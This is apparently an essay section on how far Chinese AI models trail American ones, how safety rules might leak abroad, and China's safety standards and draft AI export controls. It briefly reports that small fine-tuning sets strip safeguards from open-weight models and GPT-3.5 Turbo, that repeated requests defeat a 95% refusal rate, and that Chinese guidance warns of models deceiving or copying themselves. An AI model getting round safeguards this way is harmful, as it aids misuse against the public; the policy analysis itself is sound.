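Two government bodies have tested Chinese models. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on nine benchmarks in five fields. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published in July, covers only hacking skills. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks the gap with an index that combines many benchmarks. The table gives their results. The gap in months for GLM-5.2 is calculated from the release dates of the American models it matched.

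| Who measured it | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models, hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
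| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese with American models | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open-weight with closed models | 4 months on average |

Epoch's figure of four months compares models that anyone can download with models that their developers keep private, whatever country they come from. It doesn't measure China's lag, though the two gaps overlap because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

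CAISI adapted its method from school testing, with models in place of students and tasks in place of exam questions. It assumes that a model with ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty δ with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ)). CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models, weighting the five fields equally, to get one ability score for each. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

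The same model did much better on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, where CAISI put it level with American models that were about two months old. DeepSeek itself estimated a larger gap of three to six months in its technical paper, according to *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American foreign policy think tank.

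Some of the difference comes from the choice of tests. On a public mathematics contest, DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96%. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Private tests are the better guide because developers may have trained on public questions, deliberately or not, but there are only a few private tests.

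UK AISI found that open-weight models' lag in hacking skills had narrowed from the six to ten months seen through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks on computer networks, it matched a model from nearly seven months earlier, but DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a model seven months older. UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other skills, and thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not try to tune its set-up to them.

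Kimi K3 came out too late for that comparison. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. The assessment does not convert these results into a gap in months.

News reports also often give the gap as a percentage, which tends to make it look smaller. Stanford's annual AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 3% in October, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). These figures cannot be used in the subtraction because, when most good models score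 near the top of a test, a 3% difference could represent a few weeks of progress or most of a year.

Even a gap in months depends on how it is calculated, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Scores jump with each new model, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one. Suppose the best American model scored 145 in January and 149 in May, and a Chinese model scores 146 in July. Counting from the January model gives a lag of six months, counting from the May model gives two, and drawing a straight line between the two American scores gives five. CAISI uses fitted lines, which scaling01 also prefers.

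Epoch AI's figures have the same problem. On average, they put open-weight models four months behind the best models, which corresponds to a gap of eight points on Epoch's index. But Epoch also reports that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate gaining eight points would take almost seven months. The two estimates probably differ because the leading models have recently improved in large jumps.

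The gap may now be growing. In November Tom's Hardware reported that tighter American controls on renting chips in Asia, along with better defences against distillation, could push Chinese models up to nine months behind. It also reported that Epoch put GLM-5.3, Z.ai's August model, six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The nine-month figure is a projection that assumes the new restrictions work.

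All these comparisons use released models, so they don't cover what the laboratories have in private. If American companies test their models for longer before release than their competitors do, their real lead is larger than the measured one. On the measurements that give the lead in months, a one-off delay of two months would leave American developers ahead on all but DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks, where the two sides would be level. A delay of six months would erase the lead on about half of these measurements.

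### Whether a lead removes the pressure

Developers may feel pressure long before anyone overtakes them. If close competition makes frontrunners less careful, as in the modelling that Askell and colleagues cite, a company whose lead shrinks from six months to four might cut safety work that the floor doesn't require. Chinese companies also compete on price. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, UK AISI put the cost at $12.50 a task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A rival that cheap could shrink an American developer's budget, including its safety budget, without ever reaching the frontier.

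Amodei's answer is to make the lead as large as possible, mainly by restricting chips and distillation, so that American developers have room to slow down. Anthropic argues that this is feasible because democracies have far more computing power. Agreements with China to slow down together might also help.

Qian, who researches Chinese AI at the think tank GovAI, doubts that a larger lead would settle the debate over regulation. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could regulate comfortably, and nobody had a clear answer. Without a number, "get ahead first" can justify postponing a floor indefinitely. Chinese models have trailed in evaluations for the past year, yet commentators have kept describing China as about to catch up.

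Qian also examines two advantages that are supposed to help China catch up. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into computing. Some prominent researchers have moved back to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Qian concludes that neither advantage would matter much during a slowdown of limited length. This seems right for a delay of a few months but less certain for one of several years, because China could build more of its own chips in that time.

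Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, is less relaxed and calls the gap "narrow and fragile". Abiri agrees that it is narrow, citing a fall in the performance gap from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, but argues that a country should not give up lasting safety for an advantage that disappears within months. His evidence also helps the other side, since a rival that catches up this fast might overtake a country that adopts a floor. But if leads are this short, a Chinese lead should be short as well, and an American floor would have done less harm than its opponents fear.

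Abiri's other objection applies whatever the size of the gap. A floor also protects people from the home developers' own models, which criminals could use for cyberattacks or biological weapons and which their developers might fail to control. American rules would still reduce the danger from American models if Chinese laboratories ignored them. So even if the floor ends the race only at home, it may still be worth having, and the time home developers lose has to be weighed against the harm the floor prevents.

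A few months matter more if leads compound. Trump expects the winner of the race to gain enormous power. If AI systems can speed up AI research, a developer that is slightly ahead might pull further ahead every month, and CFR thinks this effect may already be widening the American lead. In that case, a floor would set American developers back by more than the months it takes, though they would also start from a stronger position. If abilities instead keep spreading as quickly as Abiri describes, a two-month delay is likely to be a small loss that developers make up with their next good model.

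## How a race can move abroad

The comparison of leads and delays assumed that only home developers change their behaviour. A floor could also change where AI development happens and who pays for it. When a rule at home causes unregulated activity abroad to rise, economists call the rise leakage. The leakage rate is that rise divided by the fall in the same activity at home. If a law leads home developers to train ten fewer models, and foreign developers train two more as a result, the leakage rate is 20%.

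Only the increase that the law causes counts as leakage. Chinese developers would have trained many new models in 2026 whatever California or the EU did, so those models don't count.

### Four channels

Customers may switch to foreign models if a floor makes domestic models more expensive, slower to release or more restrictive. Their money then helps pay for the foreign developer's next model. Open-weight models make switching especially easy because customers can use them without dealing with the developer.

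Companies may move some of their work abroad. They can train models there without moving staff, because engineers can run a data centre's computers from another continent. Moving researchers or a headquarters takes much longer and often achieves less, since many floors apply to any company that sells its product in the country, wherever it is based.

Investment may shift even if every existing company stays. A fund might back a start-up in Singapore instead of one in Paris, or an American company might build its next data centre overseas. The only effect at home is growth that did not happen, which is hard to observe.

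Foreign governments may loosen their rules to attract developers. They would collect the developers' taxes, while people in other countries would bear much of the risk from a dangerous model. The looser rules would also apply to developers already based in the countries that adopted them.

Which channels a floor leaves open depends partly on the fact that ties a developer to it.

| What the duty depends on | If a developer moves its training abroad | If customers switch to a foreign model |
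|---|---|---|
| Training in the country | The duty ends | The foreign developer owes nothing |
| Selling in the country | The duty continues while the model is on sale there | The foreign developer owes the same duty, though it may ignore it |
| Doing business in the country | The duty continues while the company does business there | The foreign developer owes the duty only if it also does business there |

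American states have tried both main approaches with electricity. The carbon market in the northeastern and mid-Atlantic states regulates power stations inside those states, according to Lo Prete, Tyagi and Hohl (2018). California relies on imported electricity and makes importers responsible for the emissions from the power they sell there, partly to limit leakage. A floor on sales resembles California's rule, but it works less well for downloaded models, which have no obvious importer.

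### When a floor backfires

Leakage alone does not make a floor harmful. If a floor stops ten training runs at home and two start abroad, there are still eight fewer in total. Total risk rises only if the runs abroad are much more dangerous than the ones they replace.

Suppose a floor reduces home activity by A units, each with a risk of r. Activity abroad rises by L × A units, where L is the leakage rate, and each of these is k times as risky as the unit it replaces. The change in total risk is

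(L × A × k × r) − (A × r) = A × r × (L × k − 1)

This is positive only when L × k is greater than 1. The activity abroad must therefore be more than three times as risky as the home activity if L is one third, and more than ten times as risky if L is one tenth.

The formula leaves out the main purpose of a floor, which is to make the remaining home activity safer. Suppose home developers have 100 units of activity, each with one unit of risk. A floor removes 10 of them and makes the other 90 a fifth less risky, so home risk falls by 10 + 18 = 28. With a leakage rate of one third, about 3.3 units appear abroad. The floor would raise total risk only if each of these were more than 8.4 times as risky as a home unit was before the floor.

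The formula also leaves out work already under way abroad, which can change the result in the other direction. Suppose foreign developers already have 50 units of activity, each three times as risky as a home unit, and their government relaxes its rules enough to make all of it a tenth riskier. The looser rules add 15 units of risk, more than the 11 added by the 3.3 units of activity that moved abroad. The total of 26 cancels almost the whole gain at home.

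Nobody has measured L or k for AI. A unit of activity could be a training run, an amount of computing, a release or a paying customer, and each would give a different L. GLM-5.2's weaker refusals on biology questions suggest that k is above 1 for some kinds of misuse, but nobody knows how to convert a refusal rate into a probability of harm. The formula also assumes that risk grows in proportion to activity, which may be wrong if one badly controlled model could cause a catastrophe.

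The size of the fall in activity at home is also unknown, and the leakage rate L is only a ratio. If publishing a safety framework costs a developer almost nothing, very little activity will move abroad, even if L is high.

### British banks

Economists have measured leakage in other industries, and one of the clearest cases is British banking before the 2008 financial crisis. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Capital costs more than borrowed money, so a stricter requirement tends to make a bank lend less.

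Britain's regulator at the time, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), set a separate minimum capital requirement for each bank, between 8% and 23% of its risk-weighted assets. These minimums covered British banks and the subsidiaries of foreign banks, which are separate local companies. Branches, which are part of the foreign bank, answered to their home regulators instead, usually under a flat minimum of 8%.

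Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (*Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, 2014) studied 104 regulated banks and 173 exempt branches from 1998 to 2007. When the FSA raised a bank's minimum capital requirement by one percentage point, the bank's lending growth fell by a total of 5.7 to 8 percentage points. The FSA based these requirements mostly on how a bank was organised rather than how fast it was lending, so the economists could treat the stricter requirement as the cause of the fall.

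They then matched each branch with the regulated banks that lent to the same industries. For every 1% that the rules took off the regulated banks' lending growth, the branches' lending growth rose by about 3%. The average branch was much smaller, lending £630 million a quarter against £9.5 billion for the average regulated bank, but there were more branches. The leakage rate is therefore roughly

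3.0 × (0.63 ÷ 9.5) × (173 ÷ 104) ≈ 0.33

Aiyar and colleagues estimate that the branches replaced 32.9% of the lending that the rules removed. They think total leakage was probably higher, since companies could also borrow from abroad or sell bonds. They also warn that the figure is not a definitive measure of leakage in other countries or in Britain in the future.

The study's preliminary analysis suggested that some banking groups with both a British subsidiary and an exempt branch moved loans from the subsidiary to the branch. This effect was larger than the leakage between unrelated banks. It may be the study's most relevant finding for AI, because a developer with laboratories in San Francisco and London can shift work between them without having to win customers from a competitor.

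One third is an unreliable guess for leakage in AI, because AI and banking differ in ways that push the rate in both directions. One bank's loan is much like another's, while a customer who leaves the best American model for a Chinese one usually gets a model several months behind, which suggests less leakage in AI. But lenders need local knowledge of their borrowers, which is why Aiyar and colleagues expected most of the leakage to come from branches inside Britain. A foreign AI model needs no local branch, which suggests more leakage.

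The exempt banks also had their own floor, an 8% minimum that was not far below the average British requirement of about 11%. Their loans were therefore probably a little riskier than the ones they replaced, but it is hard to believe they were three times as risky. A foreign AI developer might have no comparable minimum, in which case k could be much higher than it was for the banks.

### Carbon and pollution

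Climate policy provides more estimates, because countries charge very different prices for carbon emissions. Economists measure carbon leakage in tonnes of emissions, which do the same damage wherever they come from. The leakage rate therefore already includes the extra pollution from dirtier foreign factories and corresponds to L × k rather than L. A carbon price raises global emissions only if this rate exceeds 100%.

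The estimates are well below that. *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade* (Teusch, D'Arcangelo and colleagues, 2024) used data from 140 countries to study cement and steel plants. By a rough calculation, leakage through trade offset about 13% of the cuts that carbon prices achieved. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, 2025) estimated separate rates for manufacturing industries in different countries. The median was about 3%, but the average was 14% because some industries leaked much more than others. Rates were especially high in basic metals and in small open economies. IISD's *The State of BCAs 2025* cites an International Monetary Fund estimate of up to 25%.

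Evidence on companies that move their own production is mixed. Multinationals should be the most likely to do it, since they already operate in several countries. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2022) tracked the emissions by region of 1,122 companies from 2007 to 2014, including 261 subject to the EU's carbon market. It found no evidence that the market had pushed emissions out of Europe, even among energy-intensive companies. The paper suggests that modest differences in carbon prices do not shift emissions abroad.

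Kanzig, Marenz and Olbert, in *Carbon leakage to developing countries*, found the opposite in Africa. Some European countries have national carbon taxes in addition to the EU market. After a country introduced one, emissions rose at the African subsidiaries of its companies, compared with subsidiaries whose parent companies paid no such tax. Economists call it a pollution haven effect when stricter rules push dirty production towards places with weaker ones. The two studies may be compatible, since the African evidence concerns taxes on top of the EU's carbon price, which widened the difference in costs. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues also relied on companies' own disclosures, while Kanzig and colleagues used location data on emissions.

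*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (2026), a review of research on carbon markets, reports that computer models run before a policy starts generally predict some leakage, but their estimates vary widely. The predicted rates are usually lower when a policy covers a larger share of the world's emissions. If AI behaves similarly, an American floor should leak less than a European floor that did not bind American developers, because the American floor would cover much more of the frontier. The review also found that leakage has occurred in practice, through electricity trade between American states and companies moving investment away from carbon markets in the EU and China.

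These rates are hard to apply to AI. A cement plant is expensive to move and cement is expensive to ship, while a developer can deliver a model to another country almost for free. This suggests more leakage in AI. But a carbon price adds to the cost of every tonne, whereas a safety test is mostly a fixed cost for each model. A developer with a hundred million users can spread that cost so thinly that few would notice it in the price, though they might notice a delay.

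AI also has far fewer companies to study. D'Arcangelo and Galeotti (2025), in *Environmental policy and investment location*, used detailed company data to estimate how a country's carbon price affects the chance that a company builds there. A similar study of AI would have perhaps a dozen frontier developers, a handful of recent laws and no equivalent of a carbon price for safety duties.

### Rules that cover only some producers

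The condition that L × k must exceed 1 resembles a result in environmental economics. In a 2009 model of incomplete regulation, the economist Meredith Fowlie showed that a rule covering only some producers can leave total pollution higher than no rule at all if the exempt producers are dirtier. The rule raises the regulated companies' costs, they produce less, and the dirtier companies fill part of the gap. If the regulated companies are the dirtier ones, partial regulation can cut pollution more than a rule that covers everyone.

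Fowlie also simulated California's electricity market and found that exempting producers outside the state achieved only about a third of the emissions reduction of full coverage, at more than twice the cost per tonne. *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics* (Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan, 2012) later modelled the American cement industry, accounting for both leakage and the market power of a few large companies. In that model, charging the companies the full social cost of their emissions left society worse off, while rules that also limited leakage and market power could leave it better off.

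AI development is similarly concentrated, so a badly designed floor could have comparable side effects. But the companies in these economic models compete by producing and selling more, and a rival catching up gives them no reason to cut safety work. The models are therefore of little help in assessing the main concern in AI, that a foreign developer might take greater risks on all its AI systems because the floor had brought it closer to the lead.

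### Companies and governments that respond to each other

Leakage rates describe an average response, but the leading AI developers are few and can negotiate with governments. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, analyse the choices of governments and companies as a game. A government first regulates conduct in its own territory. Each company then complies, leaves the market or evades the rule by moving the regulated activity to a country with lighter rules while hoping to keep serving its old customers. Such evasion is a form of regulatory arbitrage, the use of differences between countries' rules to avoid the stricter ones. The government can then tolerate the evasion or extend its law to conduct abroad.

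National rules are easier to evade with digital products than with physical ones, because customs officers can seize a car at a port but cannot easily block a website. For example, Google scanned books in the United States for Google Books, and American courts ruled that this was fair use. European readers could use the service, but European copyright law did not apply to the scanning.

Even so, Lancieri and colleagues consider evasion relatively rare, partly because companies expect governments to respond. In 2018, after a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe, the US Congress passed a law that requires American companies to hand over data wherever they keep it. Similarly, a developer could pay to move its training abroad and find a year later that the law had been extended to cover it there.

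A company that saves money by moving abroad can share some of the savings with its new host country through jobs, exports and taxes, which gives the host a reason to keep its rules light. Lancieri and colleagues describe this as a form of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the companies it covers. Their example is Ireland, which attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation. Other EU countries bore some of the costs, and Luxembourg and the Netherlands responded with their own incentives.

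They expect this game to end in one of four international arrangements, or in a mixture of them.

| Arrangement | When it tends to arise | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Adapting products is cheap, and governments tolerate some evasion | Consumer protection |
| International harmonisation | Conflicting rules cost more than governments gain by keeping their own | Review of company mergers |
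| Unilateral imposition | Companies follow one large market's strict rule everywhere, and other governments do not object | Apple's adoption of USB-C chargers |
| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost | Control of online content |

Leakage would probably persist under multiple local regimes, because governments tolerate some of it. Harmonisation would remove most of the incentive for it. Under fragmentation, a government that closed its market to foreign models would stop its customers from switching to them, but developers on each side could still race each other.

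Lancieri and colleagues expect AI regulation to become mostly fragmented, with occasional cooperation, because governments increasingly treat AI leadership as a matter of national security. They think the United States and Europe might align some of their rules while isolating China. They also warn that companies could play governments off against each other until the rules become weak everywhere.

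### Chinese open-weight models

Customers outside China already use Chinese models on a large scale. Graham Webster, a China specialist at Stanford, writes in *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* (2026) that Chinese labs provide "practically all" of the up-to-date open language models and that people use them around the world. Chinese officials have reportedly discussed limiting future releases, so this supply might not continue.

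Very little of this use looks like leakage from safety floors. The leading American developers have chosen not to release their best models openly. DeepSeek released R1, the model that made Chinese open-weight models famous, in January 2025. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025, and California's law took effect in January 2026. Customers who switched before these rules applied cannot have done so because of them, although the rules could encourage more customers to switch now.

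Price is a simpler explanation, since DeepSeek V4 Pro was far cheaper than Claude Opus 4.5 in UK AISI's tests. Some customers also want to keep their data on their own computers, and others have no realistic alternative. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) points out that most countries lack the computing power to train advanced models, so downloading one is among the few ways they can build their own AI capacity.

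Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that limiting access without offering a supervised alternative displaces risk by pushing users towards foreign providers and tools that nobody monitors. His evidence includes a 2025 survey by the consultancy Gartner, in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned. He also cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips.

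These examples show that people will evade a ban when they can find a substitute. But they concern workplace bans and export controls, which deny people a product. A safety floor usually leaves the domestic product on sale, so the examples would be more relevant to a floor that let a government block a model's release.

If a floor did lead customers to switch to open-weight models, k might be fairly high. Gomes cites research by UK AISI showing that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. The developer of an open-weight model also can't monitor its users or withdraw copies already downloaded. On the other hand, open-weight models tend to be less capable than the best closed ones, which limits the harm they can do, and the safeguards of some closed models are also easy to weaken. In another study Gomes cites, researchers used OpenAI's own customisation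 service to weaken GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards with ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

Measuring the leakage would require a comparison like the one Kanzig and colleagues made in Africa. Researchers could track how much European companies used Chinese models before and after the EU's duties took effect, and compare them with similar companies in countries without a floor. They would also have to separate the effect of the duties from that of price cuts and new releases, which happen every few weeks.

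### Relocation of training and companies

Safety rules have so far given developers little reason to move, because the EU's duties mostly depend on sales in the EU. Uncertainty about how far EU copyright law reaches gives them a stronger reason. Lancieri and colleagues note that companies may therefore want to train outside the EU, but they name no company that has moved its training for this reason.

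Their examples involve products instead. Apple and Meta both held back AI models from Europe, with Meta blaming the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. This is withdrawal from a market rather than relocation, because the companies still developed the models and offered them elsewhere. The disputes were mainly about competition and data protection, not safety testing. European customers might have turned to Chinese models, but they could also have used other American ones.

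A power to suspend training, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would give developers a stronger reason to move, but they would still need enough chips in the new country. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15%. Only 30 countries have public cloud regions with specialised AI chips, and many of those regions would be too small for a frontier training run. An American developer that wanted to avoid both American and Chinese rules would have few places to go until someone built more data centres elsewhere.

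New data centres could also make it hard to tell whether a safety floor has pushed developers abroad. Developers need huge amounts of electricity, and some governments offer cheap power, quick permits or investment. If an American company built a large data centre in the Persian Gulf after Congress passed a floor, opponents would probably blame the floor, but the company might have gone there for the power anyway. Conversely, a company could move its riskiest internal research abroad while keeping training at home, and the location of training would not reveal the move.

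Governments have weakened safety rules without waiting for companies to leave. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have imposed safeguards on AI development, and Lancieri and colleagues attribute this to pressure from technology companies that invoked the innovation race. That year, an expert report for the president of the European Commission criticised the AI Act as too complex and restrictive for a continent in global competition. Neither case required anyone to measure the leakage rate, L. If legislators overestimate it, they give up protection at home to prevent a move that companies might never have made.

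## The safety rules that Chinese developers already face

Before a company opens a chatbot to the public in mainland China, it must complete an approval process that includes a security assessment. No American statute requires such approval. The kind of danger this approval covers matters for the race. Complying with a ban on politically sensitive answers takes a developer time and money, but it does not stop a model from helping someone attack a power station.

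### What a chatbot needs before it opens

The 2023 Interim Measures require a security assessment and registration for generative AI services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, which includes most public chatbots. The Measures are vague. For example, they require providers to take "effective measures" to make content more accurate, and technical standards supply the detail. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, by Bit Wise, explains a May 2024 draft of the main standard.

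Under that draft, the developer filters its training data for 31 listed risks and records where each source came from. It trains its staff to label the examples used in fine-tuning, and keeps labels that make the model more capable separate from labels that make it safer. It then tests the model's answers, or hires an agency of its choice to do so, and sends the documents to the regulator. The authorities also run their own tests before the service opens, so a developer that passes its own tests can still fail theirs. After launch, it must keep monitoring what users type and what the model replies.

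A technical document from February 2024, which the draft largely copies, set pass marks for these tests. Reviewers had to find at least 96% of a sample of the training data acceptable, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of test questions. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it was supposed to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it was supposed to answer. The second set included questions about China's political system and history, so a developer could not pass by making its model refuse all political questions.

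The final standard took effect in November 2025. It is recommended, not mandatory, but Bit Wise expected that it might become binding in practice because developers use it to prepare their applications. Several Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the requirements on tracing training data and respecting copyright were difficult to enforce.

Percentages like these make sense for content that does a little harm each time it appears, but much less sense for dangerous knowledge. If a model refuses 95% of requests for help with a weapon and each attempt is independent, someone who asks 20 times has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of getting at least one answer. Western tests for dangerous capabilities usually start instead by checking whether the model could give useful help if it did not refuse.

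### Political content and dangerous capabilities

The standard is strictest about political content. Its first category of risk includes "undermining national unity and social stability", and some requirements apply more rigorous tests to this category than to any other. Developers must keep a library of keywords for spotting forbidden material, which needs to cover only political content and discrimination.

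The rules have covered dangerous capabilities much less. The February 2024 document told developers to pay attention to long-term risks, such as models that deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help create biological and chemical weapons. It gave no further instructions on these risks, and the May 2024 draft removed the passage. A Chinese developer could therefore satisfy the draft without testing whether its model could help build a weapon.

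The government's experts have since written much more about these dangers. In September 2025 two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which researchers from Alibaba and Huawei helped to write. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the framework's warnings that terrorists could learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from AI systems, and that people could lose control of advanced models. The framework's suggested remedies include keeping sensitive weapons data out of training and building in circuit breakers for "extreme situations".

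Framework 2.0 also discusses the risks of open-weight models, including the risk that criminals will use them to train malicious ones. Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of those risks, but they find its remedy unsatisfying because it amounts to more assessment of how flaws spread from one model to the next.

The framework isn't binding. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into standards and rules much faster than the United States would, but they expect political content to remain the priority. Binding rules on weapons or loss of control would be a considerable change, because all of China's binding AI regulation so far has been motivated mainly by controlling content, and only secondarily by concerns like privacy and discrimination.

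Most recently, in early November 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planner, said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers. An official said China intended to build security measures into the development process, according to Ding and Anderson of Bloomberg. If the new standards bind developers during training, they will reach further than the Interim Measures, which exclude models never offered to the public. The announcement, as Bloomberg reported it, included no tests or thresholds, so it is too early to count it as part of a floor.

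*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), published the same month by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, goes into more detail. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led a group whose contributors included people from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, Huawei and the developer MiniMax. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, the report recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds that developers set in advance. This is close to what California asks large developers to describe in their safety frameworks. But the report does not represent any government or company, and its recommendations are not binding.

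China therefore has a fairly demanding floor, but it mostly covers a different danger. In the two-company example, the home company feared a rival that saved time by skipping safety work. A Chinese developer spends time on compliance, which narrows its advantage a little. But if it skips tests for weapons knowledge or hacking ability, the 2024 draft gives the regulator no grounds to object.

### The October 2026 draft export rules

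China's most specific rules on dangerous capabilities are in a proposal on technology exports. Since 2001 the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026 it and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed 40 additions. The official announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), lists 23 in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power.

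Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, counts six AI technologies that the draft would ban from export and 17 that would need an export licence. The banned technologies include AI that writes and disguises malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence systems or core government systems. Tools that help find software vulnerabilities would need a licence if they meet certain benchmarks, because both defenders and attackers use them.

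The draft also covers the core technology of the most advanced large models, including their weights, source code, architecture and training methods. A model qualifies if it meets any one of three tests. ChinaTalk (2026) used Epoch AI data to compare the tests with the models that Chinese developers had released by 20 October.

| Test | Chinese models that met it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
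| At least 10^26 operations in training | None. The largest used about 2 × 10^25 | Chinese developers lack the chips to reach it soon |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Four, including Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 | A developer can choose a slightly smaller design |
| Among the global top ten on performance, usage, safety, training efficiency or another measure | Depends on the ranking | The draft names no ranking body |

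The computing test is the same as California's, and no Chinese model has used more than about a fifth of the computing it requires. The parameter test matters more for Chinese developers because many of them build models in which only a small part of the network runs for each request, an approach called mixture of experts. This saves computing, so counting operations understates these models' capability, while counting parameters does not.

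The top-ten test could cover almost any model, because rankings differ and a top-ten place on a narrow one might be enough. A fairly weak model could qualify just by being widely used.

Meeting a test would not stop a company from doing business abroad. According to the ministry's answers to reporters in Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), what matters is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The table shows how this would work for a model that needs a licence.

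| How the developer offers the model abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a programming interface, app, website or online software | No licence |
| As a light version that runs on the user's own device | No licence |
| On the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Licence, with automatic approval available |
| On a customer's computers abroad | Licence |
| By publishing new weights | Licence, with automatic approval available |
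| By weights that are already public | No licence |

The ministry says automatic approval will come almost as soon as a company files. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute is less sure what this will mean in practice. Colville thinks the new requirements could delay Chinese developers in putting their best open-weight models on foreign cloud services, or prevent them from doing so.

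One part of the package already applies. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the ministry before they export any of the 40 technologies, even if the export began earlier and is still under way. They must register if they

- sell the technology to a foreign owner
- license it for use abroad
- pass ownership or control of it to a foreign company
- do anything else that the ministry later specifies.

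Registration is mainly meant to show the government what companies are exporting, and it isn't a licence. While the proposal was still a draft, ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that had created such a system. ChinaTalk connects the duty to register changes of ownership with Manus, an agent start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, and the deal was reversed after a Chinese security review. Under the new rules, a company that moved abroad in the same way would still need permission for the sale.

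The consultation closed on 15 November, and no final catalogue had appeared by early December. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm summary of 20 November, described the scope of the controls and the registration duty as unsettled. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still treated the additions as a proposal. The prohibitions and licences were therefore not yet in force, and the ministry could still change the three tests.

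### What developers have already changed

Some developers changed their products without waiting for the final text. In November Ding and Anderson reported that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had less offensive hacking ability and more defensive ability than before. Tencent removed some hacking functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it that month, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, although earlier Qwen models are among the most downloaded in the world.

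When a developer publishes a model's weights, how it reduced the model's hacking ability makes a large difference. Training the model to refuse gives little protection, because users can remove safeguards. Leaving the relevant material out of training gives an attacker less to recover, though an attacker with the right data and some computing power could teach it to the model again. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that leaving the material out was a good balance between cost and effectiveness but "not perfect".

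The changes have a limited effect because the older models are still available. CrowdStrike, an American security company, said in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Bloomberg's report cites no independent measurement of how much ability the new models lost. The best check would be for UK AISI or CAISI to run the same simulated attacks on Kimi K3.1 Pro as they ran on Kimi K3.

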